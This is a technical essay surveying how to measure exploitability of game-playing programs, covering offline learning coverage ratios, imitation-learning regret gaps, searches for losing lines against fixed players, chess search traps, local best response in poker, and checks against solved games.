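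When errors cluster, most trees are safer and a few are much worse. If errors come in clumps of 100, an average of 1.1 errors per tree means about one tree in 90 contains a clump and the rest contain no errors. An opponent who searches a single tree will probably find nothing, but one who keeps searching will eventually find a tree with 100 errors, where the player can't escape by varying one move.

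### Which positions the data have to cover

Coverage ratios also appear in research on learning games from a fixed set of records, without playing new ones. This research is about training data, but part of it also applies to tests. If a safe player and an exploitable one behave identically on a dataset, they will get the same score on any measure computed from that dataset.

The researchers usually work with *Markov games*, in which the players' moves, sometimes together with chance, determine the next position and the rewards. The learner's goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies have zero exploitability. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium, which I'll call the gap, adds the two players' shortfalls, so it is twice the exploitability defined earlier.

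With only one decision-maker, records of a good policy are enough to learn one. Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that when there is an opponent, the data must cover equilibrium play and also whatever can happen when one player sticks to the equilibrium and the other plays any strategy.

The proof uses two games. In each, two players simultaneously choose one of two moves, and the table gives the first player's payoff. The games differ in a single entry.

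| | Second player: move 1 | Second player: move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player: move 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player: move 2 | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

Both players should choose move 1 in game A and move 2 in game B. Suppose the learner has unlimited records of every combination of moves except the one where the games differ. The records include the equilibrium of both games, but the learner can't tell which game it is playing. Its best hedge is to have each player choose between the moves with equal probability, which leaves a gap of 0.25 in either game.

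Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns. The first player then has to decide whether move 2 is sound, which depends on a reply that never appears in the records. Chess players can face the same problem when they prepare an opening from a database.

To measure how well a dataset covers these one-sided deviations, Cui and Du define

$$C^* = \max\left\{\max_{\nu,s,a,b}\frac{d^{\mu^*,\nu}(s,a,b)}{\rho(s,a,b)},\;\; \max_{\mu,s,a,b}\frac{d^{\mu,\nu^*}(s,a,b)}{\rho(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

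Here $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ are the equilibrium policies, $d$ is how often the two policies in its superscript produce position $s$ with moves $a$ and $b$ at a given point in the game, and $\rho$ is how often that combination appears at that point in the dataset. If $C^*$ is finite, the equilibrium is learnable. In turn-based games, their algorithm reaches a gap of order $\sqrt{C^* S H^3/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of positions, $H$ the length of the game and $n$ the number of recorded games. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

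The data requirement therefore rises in proportion to $C^*$, and a ratio a million times larger calls for a million times as many games. (Since $S$ counts positions, the formula gives no usable number for chess or Go.)

The ratio can't be small when players have many choices. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, point out that $C^*$ is at least the number of moves open to the player with more options. An opponent with 30 legal moves can choose any one of them every time, but we have to divide the dataset's records among all 30. Each position's share shrinks further with every move. Even if we spread our records evenly over the last level of the tree described above, each of its 10,000 positions gets one record in 10,000.

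*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls checking the condition circular, because we would already need to know the equilibrium to find out whether the data are good enough to learn it. The $C$ in the union bound avoids this problem because it refers to the fixed player, which we already have. But it covers every possible opponent, and finding the one who reaches the player's errors most often can be as hard as finding a best response.

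Other work shows that the data don't always need to cover every deviation. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023), the error bound trades off how well the data cover a deviation against how much that deviation gains. If the opponent's best deviation is missing from the data but another is well covered and does almost as well, the learner can rely on the second. Zhang and colleagues agree that in the worst case the data must cover every deviation, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) still assumes this coverage.

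### Perfect copies that still lose

*Behavioural cloning* trains a program to reproduce an expert's recorded moves. AlphaGo's first policy network learned this way. The theory of behavioural cloning shows that even 100% agreement with the expert can guarantee little.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two ways a copy can fall short of the expert it learned from. In their running example, the copy is an app that recommends routes to drivers, and the expert is an older app. The *value gap* is how much worse off a driver can be with the new app when everyone follows its recommendations. The *regret gap* is how much more a driver can gain by disobeying the new app than by disobeying the old one. In a two-player game, the value gap compares results when neither player deviates, and the regret gap corresponds to exploitability.

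Write $J(\sigma)$ for one agent's result when everyone follows the copy $\sigma$, and $J(\sigma,\phi)$ for that agent's result after switching to a deviation $\phi$. With $\sigma_E$ for the expert, the gain from deviating splits into

$$J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma) = \big[J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma_E,\phi)\big] + \big[J(\sigma_E,\phi)-J(\sigma_E)\big] + \big[J(\sigma_E)-J(\sigma)\big].$$

The last bracket is the value gap, which good copying makes small. The middle bracket is what the agent would gain by deviating from the expert, and this gain is never positive at an equilibrium. The first bracket is the difference between the copy and the expert after the deviation, in positions that may be missing from the expert's records, so accuracy on those records does not limit this difference.

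Tang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy can still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. In their example, the expert's recommendations lead every game down one path, and the copy recommends the same moves at every position on it. One agent can leave the path at the start and reach a position missing from the records, where the copy may recommend anything. More records don't help, because none would include that position.

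*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) extends this result to games of unlimited length and gives a condition that removes the problem. If the expert visits every position, however rarely, then a copy that exactly matches how often the expert reaches each position and makes each move there must play the same policy as the expert, so its gap is zero.

Reaching each position as often as an expert does not ensure that a program plays as well as the expert. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-position game in which a copy visits each position as often as the expert but gets there by different moves and does far worse. A test that only checked whether a program's games reach the same positions as expert games would not detect the difference.

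Full coverage is much less help when the copy is imperfect. Suppose it disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's own positions. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,u\,H}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the expert's visit rate at the least-visited position and $u$ is the most that one deviating step can cost the expert. No coverage ratio can exceed $1/\beta$, so this is essentially the union bound again with a price on each error. They also construct a game in which the regret gap really is this large, which means that nobody can improve the formula for games in general.

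The least-visited position may be one that no sensible opponent would aim for. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, therefore use only the positions that best responses reach. For cloned policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \;\le\; C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

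Here $N$ is the number of recorded games, $|S|$ the number of positions, $|A|$ the larger of the two players' move counts, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of a game. $C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ is the sum of two coverage ratios, one for each seat. Each ratio compares how often a position comes up when a best response to the copy plays against the expert with how often it comes up in the expert's own games. The square root shrinks as $N$ grows, but more records of the same kind need not shrink $C$.

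If a best response leads to positions that never appear in the records, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every method that learns only from records, there is a game in which the expected gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with infinite data. This holds even if the learner knows exactly which position follows from every combination of moves.

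An opponent can also exploit a copy by playing badly. Chess masters seldom play unsound gambits against each other because they know how to refute them. Their games therefore contain few examples of the refutations, and a program that copies those games may not find them. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) formalizes this idea as a theorem. In its example, one player can enter a branch of the game that loses against the expert. Equilibrium play avoids that branch, so the copy never learns how to punish a player who enters it.

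The paper calls this deviation irrational, though it is sensible against the copy. The example also weakens a remark by Freihaut and colleagues, who expected cloning to work well when each expert policy is the only best response to the other. Even then, a best response to the copy may enter the losing branch, which a best response to the expert avoids.

The ratio that matters is therefore $C_{\max}$, the largest over all deviations, sensible or not. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), which summarises these results, a learner that has only records needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ of them to reduce the gap to $\varepsilon$. Cloning achieves that rate, so no other method can do much better with the same records in the worst case.

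### What the theorems leave open

These impossibility results concern games the researchers constructed for the purpose. None of them shows that the same is true of chess or Go, or that a particular program has a flaw an opponent can reach. In some games, errors also do much less harm.

Bergerault and colleagues study games where every player has a *dominant strategy*, a policy that is best whatever the others do. If the expert's policies are dominant, a cloning error of $\varepsilon$ among $n$ players leaves a gap of at most $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound has no coverage ratio because the expert's own policy remains a best response to the copy. Chess and Go don't seem to fit this case, since a trap that wins against a weak opponent may lose against a strong one.

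They also have a more general version. Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the most that a player's best response can change, measured on the expert's positions, when the others' play changes by $\varepsilon$. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

When $\delta$ is small, small errors give an opponent little reason to change plans. This property is called *best-response continuity*, and it can fail badly. In one example, a copy of an expert player errs only in a position at the end of a long chain. The expert rarely reaches that position, so the error barely affects the copy's accuracy, but it completely changes the opponent's best response. One proposed remedy is to reward players for keeping some randomness in their moves, which should make such jumps smaller.

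They also prove that computing the smallest gap compatible with a given copying error is as hard as finding an equilibrium, even when the game is fully known. The proof relies on games in which the players' interests need not be opposed. It doesn't explain the difficulty of chess and Go, which comes from their size, since zero-sum games given as a payoff table are easy to solve.

A learner can also avoid the coverage problem by querying the expert during training. Tang and colleagues propose an algorithm, BLADES, that tries out deviations, queries the expert in the resulting positions, and trains on the answers. This removes the factor $1/\beta$ from their bound. Another of their algorithms, MALICE, gives more weight to records of positions that deviations reach more often instead of querying the expert, but it works only if the expert's records cover every position. Both algorithms must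 go through every possible deviation, and Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of positions.

Freihaut and colleagues offer two more efficient methods. MAIL-BRO repeatedly computes a best response to the current copy and queries the expert on positions that come up when the two play each other. MURMAIL avoids computing a best response by training an opponent to seek out positions where the copy and the expert disagree most, and querying the expert there.

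Avoiding the coverage ratio this way makes the data requirement grow faster as the target gap shrinks. Halving the target gap takes about four times as much data with cloning. By the proven rates, it takes 16 times as many questions with MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many with MURMAIL.

The researchers compared cloning with MURMAIL on a small game where they could set the coverage ratio. When the ratio was infinite, cloning failed but MURMAIL still reduced the gap. Cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL when the ratio was finite.

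The biggest difference between the learners in these theorems and actual game programs is that the learners aren't given the full rules. Cui and Du's learner has to infer the payoffs from the data. An imitation learner isn't given the payoffs, so it can't tell a good move from a bad one in an unfamiliar position. In the analysis by Freihaut and colleagues, the cloned policy picks a move at random in such positions. A chess program is given the definition of checkmate. It can search ahead or play against itself, and its network may generalize usefully from similar positions. A program may therefore learn safe play in chess or Go despite missing records, but a high score on the available records is not evidence that it has.

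## Searching a fixed player's replies for losing lines

To find out whether an opponent can force a program to lose, we can freeze the program, try every move the opponent could make, see how the program replies, and repeat to a chosen depth.

### The algorithm and its cost

The procedure below takes a starting position, a limit of $K$ opponent moves, and a program that always plays the same move in the same position. It reports every *losing line*, meaning a sequence of legal opponent moves and the program's replies that ends in a loss the program could have avoided.

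```
SEARCH(s, k, line):                # begin with SEARCH(start, K, empty)
    if the game is over at s:
        if the fixed player lost and AVOIDABLE(line):
            report line
    else if it is the fixed player's turn at s:
        a = the fixed player's move at s
        SEARCH(position after a, k, line + a)
    else if k > 0:
        for each legal opponent move b at s:
            SEARCH(position after b, k - 1, line + b)

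AVOIDABLE(line):
    for each position t in line where the fixed player had to move:
        if the oracle's value of t is a win or draw for the fixed player:
            return true
    return false
```

The second part is there because some losses are unavoidable. In the eight-counter game, whoever moves second loses to perfect play, so without this check the search would report losing lines even for a perfect program. In chess or Go, we have to replace the oracle with a long search by a strong engine, which gives good evidence that the loss was avoidable but doesn't prove it.

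A line can pass the check without adding to exploitability if the program starts from a lost position, the opponent blunders, and the program blunders in return. We exclude such cases by applying the oracle only to the starting position.

To find a line that beats one fixed program, we branch only on the opponent's moves and follow the single reply the program makes to each. We would have to search every possible reply to prove that the position is lost however the player responds.

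A Connect Four player has at most seven columns to choose from. If the program's replies are fixed, eight opponent moves give at most $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, lines. Searching both players' moves over the same 16 plies would give up to $7^{16}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$. The search over only the opponent's moves needs the program's reply in up to 6.7 million positions, which would take just under two hours at a thousandth of a second per reply, or 78 days at one second per reply.

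This comparison exaggerates the saving. A two-sided search can use *alpha-beta pruning* to skip lines that good players would never enter, and in the ideal case it examines only about twice $7^8$ lines. But this search finds the game value, and we can't infer from that whether this particular program can achieve it.

The number of lines to search still rises quickly with the number of legal moves. With 30 legal moves per turn, as in a typical chess position, five opponent moves give 24 million lines and six give 729 million. On an empty Go board, three opponent moves give about 46 million.

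Many lines reach the same position, so the search can store each position with the number of moves the opponent had left and skip it if it turns up again with no more moves left. This can save a lot of work. In the game with 1,001 counters, the opponent needs 334 moves to beat the program that errs at five. Trying every sequence of that length would mean searching about $10^{100}$ lines, but the opponent faces only 335 different piles.

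The search can safely treat different routes to the same board as one position only if the program's reply depends only on the current position. Maharaj, Polson and Turk explain in *Chess AI* (2021) that AlphaZero's chess network also takes in the piece locations from the last eight plies. Two routes to the same board can therefore produce different replies, so the search has to store the recent history too.

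Where positions can repeat, the depth limit still stops the search. But the search reports only losses, so it misses a program that shuffles its pieces forever in a won position. The network that kept its queen but rarely delivered mate would pass. To catch that network, we have to count a draw from a won position as a failure.

### Random replies and search budgets

If the program chooses its replies at random, each possible reply needs its own branch again. Let $V(s)$ be the program's expected result from position $s$ against the best opponent, with $T(s,a)$ the position after move $a$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the program plays $a$. Then

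$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\min_b V(T(s,b)) & \text{if the opponent moves at } s,\\[2pt] \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V(T(s,a)) & \text{if the program moves at } s.\end{cases}$$

When the search reaches its depth limit, it can count every unfinished game as a win for the program. The program's true worst-case result is then no better than the value we calculate.

We can avoid the extra branches by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. This makes the program deterministic, but any losing line we find may work only for that seed, which a real opponent wouldn't know.

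Changing the program's search budget changes the fixed player. A line that beats the program at 100 visits may fail at 1,000, and the program may lose to different lines at the larger budget, so we have to repeat the whole search for losing lines at each budget.

Limiting the program by time makes its replies even harder to reproduce. In their strength tests, Timbers and colleagues gave each program 100 milliseconds per move, and their AlphaZero agent ran 16 threads. With settings like these, the reply can depend on how busy the computer is, so a losing line that worked once may fail when replayed. A fixed number of visits, a single thread and a fixed seed make the replies much easier to reproduce.

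### What a result proves

A losing line proves that the player can be beaten, and anyone with the same program and settings can verify it by replaying the moves. Checking the line takes only as many replies as it contains, however long the search took.

If the search finds no losing line, no opponent can beat this program within $K$ moves from these starting positions at these settings. In a small enough game, $K$ can cover the longest possible game, and the search then shows whether any opponent can beat the program from that starting position at these settings.

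If the search stops before the end of the game, it may miss that the program has already given up a winning position, a problem called the *horizon effect*. In the eight-counter game, the program that errs at five gives up its win after one opponent move, but the opponent needs three moves to finish, so a search limited to two opponent moves finds no loss. In the 1,001-counter game, even a search limited to 333 opponent moves finds no loss.

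An oracle solves this problem by letting us compare the game value before and after each of the program's replies. We report the first drop, since a perfect opponent can win from there. In the eight-counter game, one opponent move is then enough to expose the error. An engine has a horizon too, so using one instead of an oracle only moves the horizon further away.

### How common shallow traps are in chess

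A shallow search is useful if the game punishes some mistakes quickly. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how often chess does. They describe a player as *at risk* if some legal move would let the opponent force a win within $k$ plies, whatever the player does next. The position after that move is a *level-$k$ search trap*. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins. (The paper's formal definition counts only the winner's moves, but its experiments count plies.)

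A trap depends only on the game, while a losing line also depends on how the program plays. Every losing line contains a trap of some level, because at some point the program moved from a position where it could still avoid losing to one where it couldn't. If the program then defends badly, it may lose sooner than the trap's level suggests.

The researchers took positions from 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of the positions had a trap of level 5 or lower, meaning one wrong move would have allowed mate in three moves or fewer. In 200 games where a third of the moves were random and a simple chess heuristic chose the rest, the figure was as high as 15%. With 200 positions in each sample, the grandmaster figure could easily be off by four percentage points. It counts every position with a trap, whether or not the grandmaster fell into it.

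An exhaustive search of $k+1$ plies always finds a level-$k$ trap. The researchers compared it with UCT, an early form of Monte Carlo tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They let UCT examine about as many positions as the exhaustive search did. The table shows UCT's estimates on one board for each level. A score of −1 means a certain loss, so the trap move should score close to −1.

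| Trap on the board | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT may have missed the traps partly because it hardly searched the trap move. The researchers therefore started it inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as the exhaustive search needed. It identified the level-3 trap, but its estimates for the level-5 and level-7 traps stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win. UCT averages the results of the lines it tries, so many harmless lines can outweigh one that wins for the opponent.

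Most bad moves in chess lose material instead of allowing immediate mate. In a later paper, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, extended the definition to cover them. Let $h$ be a function that scores positions from the opponent's side, and choose a threshold $\Delta$. A move leads into a *soft trap* if the opponent can then force a position $s'$ with

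$$h(s') \ge h(s) + \Delta.$$

At least one soft trap appeared in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games. A position counted as a soft trap if a two-ply search and an eight-ply search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. We can't compare the 52% directly with the 12%, because the 12% is a share of positions, not games.

One of their examples also shows the horizon effect. Black is in check, and a two-ply search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can stall for two moves with a bishop check and free the rook, but still loses a queen and a rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search finds the right defence, a one-square pawn move that stops White's pawn from becoming a threat.

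Giving UCT a better way to judge positions didn't solve the problem. The researchers replaced its random games with the evaluation function from GNU Chess, a conventional chess program. Even with 50,000 iterations, UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply exhaustive search using the same function. But the weakness depends on the game. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that both kinds of search play Mancala well.

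### The mate that Leela missed

Programs modelled on AlphaZero play chess far better than UCT did, but they still mostly search moves that look promising, so they can miss a win that starts with an unpromising move.

Maharaj and colleagues tested two engines on Plaskett's puzzle, a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. In the corrected version, White is behind in material but can force mate in 15 moves. In the solution, White begins with a knight check and soon sacrifices the knight.

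After examining 60 million positions, Leela Chess Zero hadn't found the mate, and it rated the winning first move below at least three others. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different knight move and only 7.4% on the winning one. Its network had started with a milder preference, giving the wrong knight move a probability of 15.8% and the right one 7.4%. The search widened the gap, because the sacrifice looks bad until the whole mate is visible. (The paper lists a third move as Leela's favourite. That is hard to square with these shares, since programs of this kind normally play the move they searched most.)

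Leela may have been close to finding the mate. It had examined about 4.4 million positions after the winning move, and when the researchers played that move for it, it found the mate after 5.5 million. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Selective search can therefore be very efficient once it starts from the right move.

Stockfish 14 solved the puzzle from the start in about 24 minutes, at a reported depth of 37 plies, although the mate is only 30 plies deep. The reported depth is nominal because Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that look poor and skips some lines altogether. If it searched for losing lines and found none at a reported depth of 30, there could still be a loss within 30 plies.

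Even against a fixed player, we can't search every line 15 opponent moves deep, because 30 choices per move give about $10^{22}$ lines. We can instead search every line for the first few moves and only the promising ones after that. Any losing line we find this way is as valid as one from an exhaustive search, but finding none rules out losses only within the part we searched exhaustively.

Plaskett's puzzle is a single position that its composer designed to be hard, so this test doesn't show how often Leela misses wins in ordinary games.

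### Finer scores than "beatable"

In a perfect-information game, a best response to a deterministic program always gets the same result, whether a win, a draw or a loss. If best play leads to a draw, as most people believe it does in chess, the program's shortfall in each seat is either 0 or 1, so its exploitability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Timbers and colleagues compared a strong but beatable program with one that always resigns, and concluded that exploitability has no meaningful interpretation for such players. That seems too strong, since a score of zero would still be a valuable guarantee. But a score above zero shows very little about how hard the program is to beat.

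A search can provide more detailed scores, such as the length of the *shortest losing line*, which we find by raising $K$ one move at a time until a loss appears. This length measures how far ahead an opponent must plan, but a short line may still be hard to find among millions of others.

Another measure is the share of starting positions from which an opponent can force an avoidable loss. The table gives both measures for three programs that play the eight-counter game. The player to move can win from six of the eight piles.

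| Program | Accuracy | Exploitability | Shortest losing line from eight | Winnable piles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs only at seven | 87.5% | 0 | None | 1 of 6 |
| Errs only at five | 87.5% | 1 | 3 opponent moves | 3 of 6 |
| Errs wherever it can | 37.5% | 1 | 3 opponent moves | 5 of 6 |

The share of piles lost is different for each of the three programs, while each of the other scores is the same for two of them. However, this share depends on which starting positions we choose, just as held-out accuracy depends on the test set. The program that errs at seven loses one pile only because we included seven among the starting positions.

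A third score is the amount of search needed to find the first loss, counted in replies from the program or in complete lines. If $L$ of $N$ lines lead to a loss and we try them in random order, we will find the first loss after $(N+1)/(L+1)$ tries on average. With ten losing lines among the 5.8 million in the Connect Four example, that is about 524,000 tries. A search that tries good moves first may need far fewer, so we can compare two programs fairly only if we use the same search on both. Timbers and colleagues prefer a version of this score, the amount of training an opponent needs.

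### When a losing line isn't a mistake

When players can't see everything, a perfect player may lose quickly without having made a mistake. In Fog of War chess, for example, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The game ends when someone captures the king, and a player may not know that their king is under attack.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. But Obscuro can lose as Black after making only two moves. White advances the c-pawn two squares, and Obscuro answers with the d-pawn. White then moves the queen to a4, where it attacks the king along a diagonal. If Obscuro pushes the d-pawn again without seeing the threat, White takes the king.

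Black could always guard against the queen, but White might instead develop a knight and win a pawn. No single Black move stops both threats, so White can gain by mixing the two plans, and Black has to take some risk. Obscuro rarely reaches this position because it opens with that d-pawn move in only 0.9% of its games as Black.

Of 10,000 games Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves per side. In all ten, one player failed to guard the king against a queen on this diagonal or the matching one for White. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably consistent with optimal play, but they didn't compute Obscuro's exploitability. They also point out that even a perfect player would sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random, although Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against one.

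To identify a flaw in the program's play in a game with hidden information, we have to average the results over the program's random choices and everything the opponent can't see.

The searching opponent must also choose its moves using only the information available to a player in the game. Positions that a player can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the opponent must use the same strategy throughout each set. Timbers and colleagues warn that a search with access to the hidden information would produce an opponent that uses more information than a best response is allowed to use.

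*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that a single backward pass can still find a best response when information is hidden. A search that starts mid-game can also begin with only the positions that the searching player considers possible.

### Local best response in poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player poker game in which players can bet any amount they have, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for a full backward pass. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that needs less computation, called *local best response* (LBR), which searches only one action ahead.

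Local best response (LBR) needs the probability that the bot takes each action with each possible hand. It starts by assigning equal probability to every hand the bot could hold. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the exact probabilities of the bot's hands.

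LBR then considers each bet it could make. Let $f$ be the chance that the bot folds, $w$ the chance that LBR wins if it doesn't, $P$ the chips in the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to stay in, and $x$ the extra amount it bets. If nobody bets again, the expected gain is

$$U(x) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+x) - (1-w)(c+x)\big].$$

LBR does the same kind of calculation for calling and picks the action with the highest expected gain, folding if none is above zero. It plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on how much the bot can lose.

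Lisý and Bowling tested four bots built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Bot | Loss when LBR only folds or calls | Largest loss LBR found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
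| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Allowing for chance, each bot lost more than 3,180 units per hand, over four times what it would have lost by always folding. The match results didn't reveal these losses, since fewer than 24 units per hand separated the top three bots in the 2016 competition. The winner wasn't available for testing. Slumbot beat Act1 when they played each other, but LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

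Much of the weakness came from how the bots grouped similar hands to make the game small enough to solve. LBR won heavily even when it used only bet sizes the Hyperborean bots had prepared for, so unfamiliar bets weren't the main cause.

LBR can also miss large weaknesses because it looks only one action ahead and so tends to bet too early. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 574 per hand from Hyperborean 2014. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds, it won 4,675.

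In another test, the bot distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. Using only those sizes, LBR lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response would have won 90. With 56 sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. The first result alone could have made the bot seem safe. Timbers and colleagues found a similar problem with a player that chooses its actions at random. LBR won only 65% as much as an exact best response, because winning more requires looking several steps ahead.

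### Exact scores in small games

In smaller hidden-information games, researchers can calculate the worst case exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the procedure for a neural network. The researchers record the network's move probabilities in every information set, then find each player's best response by backward induction. They use the game's true rules rather than the program's learned model, so errors in that model can't distort the score.

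This approach can now handle some fairly large games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that calculates exact exploitability in five of them, and used it to compare learning methods across more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed for imperfect-information games did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to make successful actions more likely.

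Exact scores can also show which part of a program makes it easier to exploit. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise tree-search programs, which they selected by match results. They then calculated exact best responses in Kuhn poker (12 information sets), Leduc poker (936) and Liar's dice (24,576).

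The new search code reduced exploitability in all three games. In Leduc poker, it did better with 100 simulations per move than an AlphaZero-style search did with 1,000. Adding move probabilities and position estimates written by the language model lowered exploitability further in the two larger games, to 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's dice.

Adding another component, which guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its actions, had the opposite effect, raising exploitability to 1.21 in Leduc poker and 0.57 in Liar's dice. The researchers think this is because a worst-case opponent can act deceptively and lead the program to guess wrong.

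## Solved games, where both scores can be checked

In small board games, we can also compute exact best responses, and an oracle can check every move, so we can compute both scores exactly for the same program. In practice, researchers have often measured accuracy exactly but then played the program against whatever opponent was convenient, so the worst-case score is often weaker evidence than it looks.

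### Where the right answers come from

A solver works out positions on demand. For Connect Four, Kong and colleagues used one by Pascal Pons, which searches to the end of the game with alpha-beta pruning and stores the positions it has already solved. It gives each move a score instead of just a result. A move that wins at once, with $m$ discs already on the board, scores

$$\frac{43-m}{2},$$

rounded down. The solver passes these scores back up the tree, reversing the sign at each ply. A positive score means a forced win, zero a draw and a negative score a forced loss, and quicker wins score higher. The only winning first move is the centre column. It scores 1, so against the best defence the first player wins with the last of their 21 discs.

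Chomp, Nim and the counter game are *impartial* games, in which both players have the same moves available. Solvers for these games can use *Grundy numbers*. A position's Grundy number is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that isn't the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position with Grundy number zero is lost for the player to move, so a winning move is any that reaches one. In the counter game, the Grundy number is the remainder when the pile is divided by three, so the losing piles are the multiples of three.

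Chess endings need another method, because positions can repeat. *Retrograde analysis* starts from every checkmate and works backwards, recording which positions are won and how many moves the mate takes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for seven-piece endings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used endgame tables to count the wrong moves that Leela Chess Zero makes with three and four pieces on the board. They tested an intermediate and a strong version, each with its network alone and with full search, which separates the mistakes that search corrects from those it doesn't. Haque's (2021) thesis of the same title extended the work to five pieces.

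An oracle can also be wrong. Garrido Merchán checked his chess tables against independently published results. The position counts for king and rook against king matched exactly, as did the longest forced mates, which were 16 moves with a rook and 10 with a queen. In another attempt at the same task, a language model wrote both a network and its oracle, and both wrongly treated it as illegal for the lone king to capture an undefended rook. A check of every position for illegal moves did not reveal the error, which appeared only when the model played out full games.

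A correct oracle provides a perfect opponent, but perfect play is not always a best response to a particular program. A perfect opponent in a losing position has no reason to prefer moves that lead to the program's mistakes. In the eight-counter game, the program that errs at five opens by leaving six. Every reply loses in theory, so a perfect opponent may take two and leave four, and the program wins. A best response takes one instead, leaving five, where the program errs.

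### Checking every position

Garrido Merchán's chess networks belong to a set of ten, for games of varying complexity, with Nim the simplest. A language model wrote the weights by turning each game's rules into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a move completes a line. The network scores each move by adding points for the conditions it meets, and the most urgent conditions are worth so many points that lesser ones can't outweigh them. For most of the small games, the model also solved the game in advance and stored a correct move for each position where this scoring chose a wrong one.

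The largest of the small games was Connect Four on a board four columns wide and five rows high, with three in a row to win. It has 104,399 positions in which the game isn't over. From each one, the network played against every legal reply by the opponent at every turn until the game ended. Its worst result always matched the game value, and the check took about 100 seconds. Networks for five other games, including Othello on a 4×4 board, were also exact in every position.

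These networks have 100% accuracy and zero exploitability. Checking each move once would have been enough to establish both, because positions in these games can't repeat.

Before the model added the stored corrections, its rules of thumb for the small Connect Four board were right in 99.28% of positions, or all but 751. That would look excellent on a held-out test, but an opponent might still be able to force the game into one of the 751. In Dots and Boxes on a two-by-two grid, the rules of thumb failed in 13.6% of positions. Completing a box whenever possible is sometimes a mistake, because leaving one can gain more later.

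### When the board is too big to check

Full-size Connect Four has around $10^{13}$ positions, too many to solve and store in this way, so the network for that board had only its rules of thumb. It won 99.8% of games moving first and 99.5% moving second against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 games against a program that searched four plies ahead, a weak opponent by the standards of a solved game. The full-size Othello network won about 87% of its games against random moves and lost all 800 against a three-ply search.

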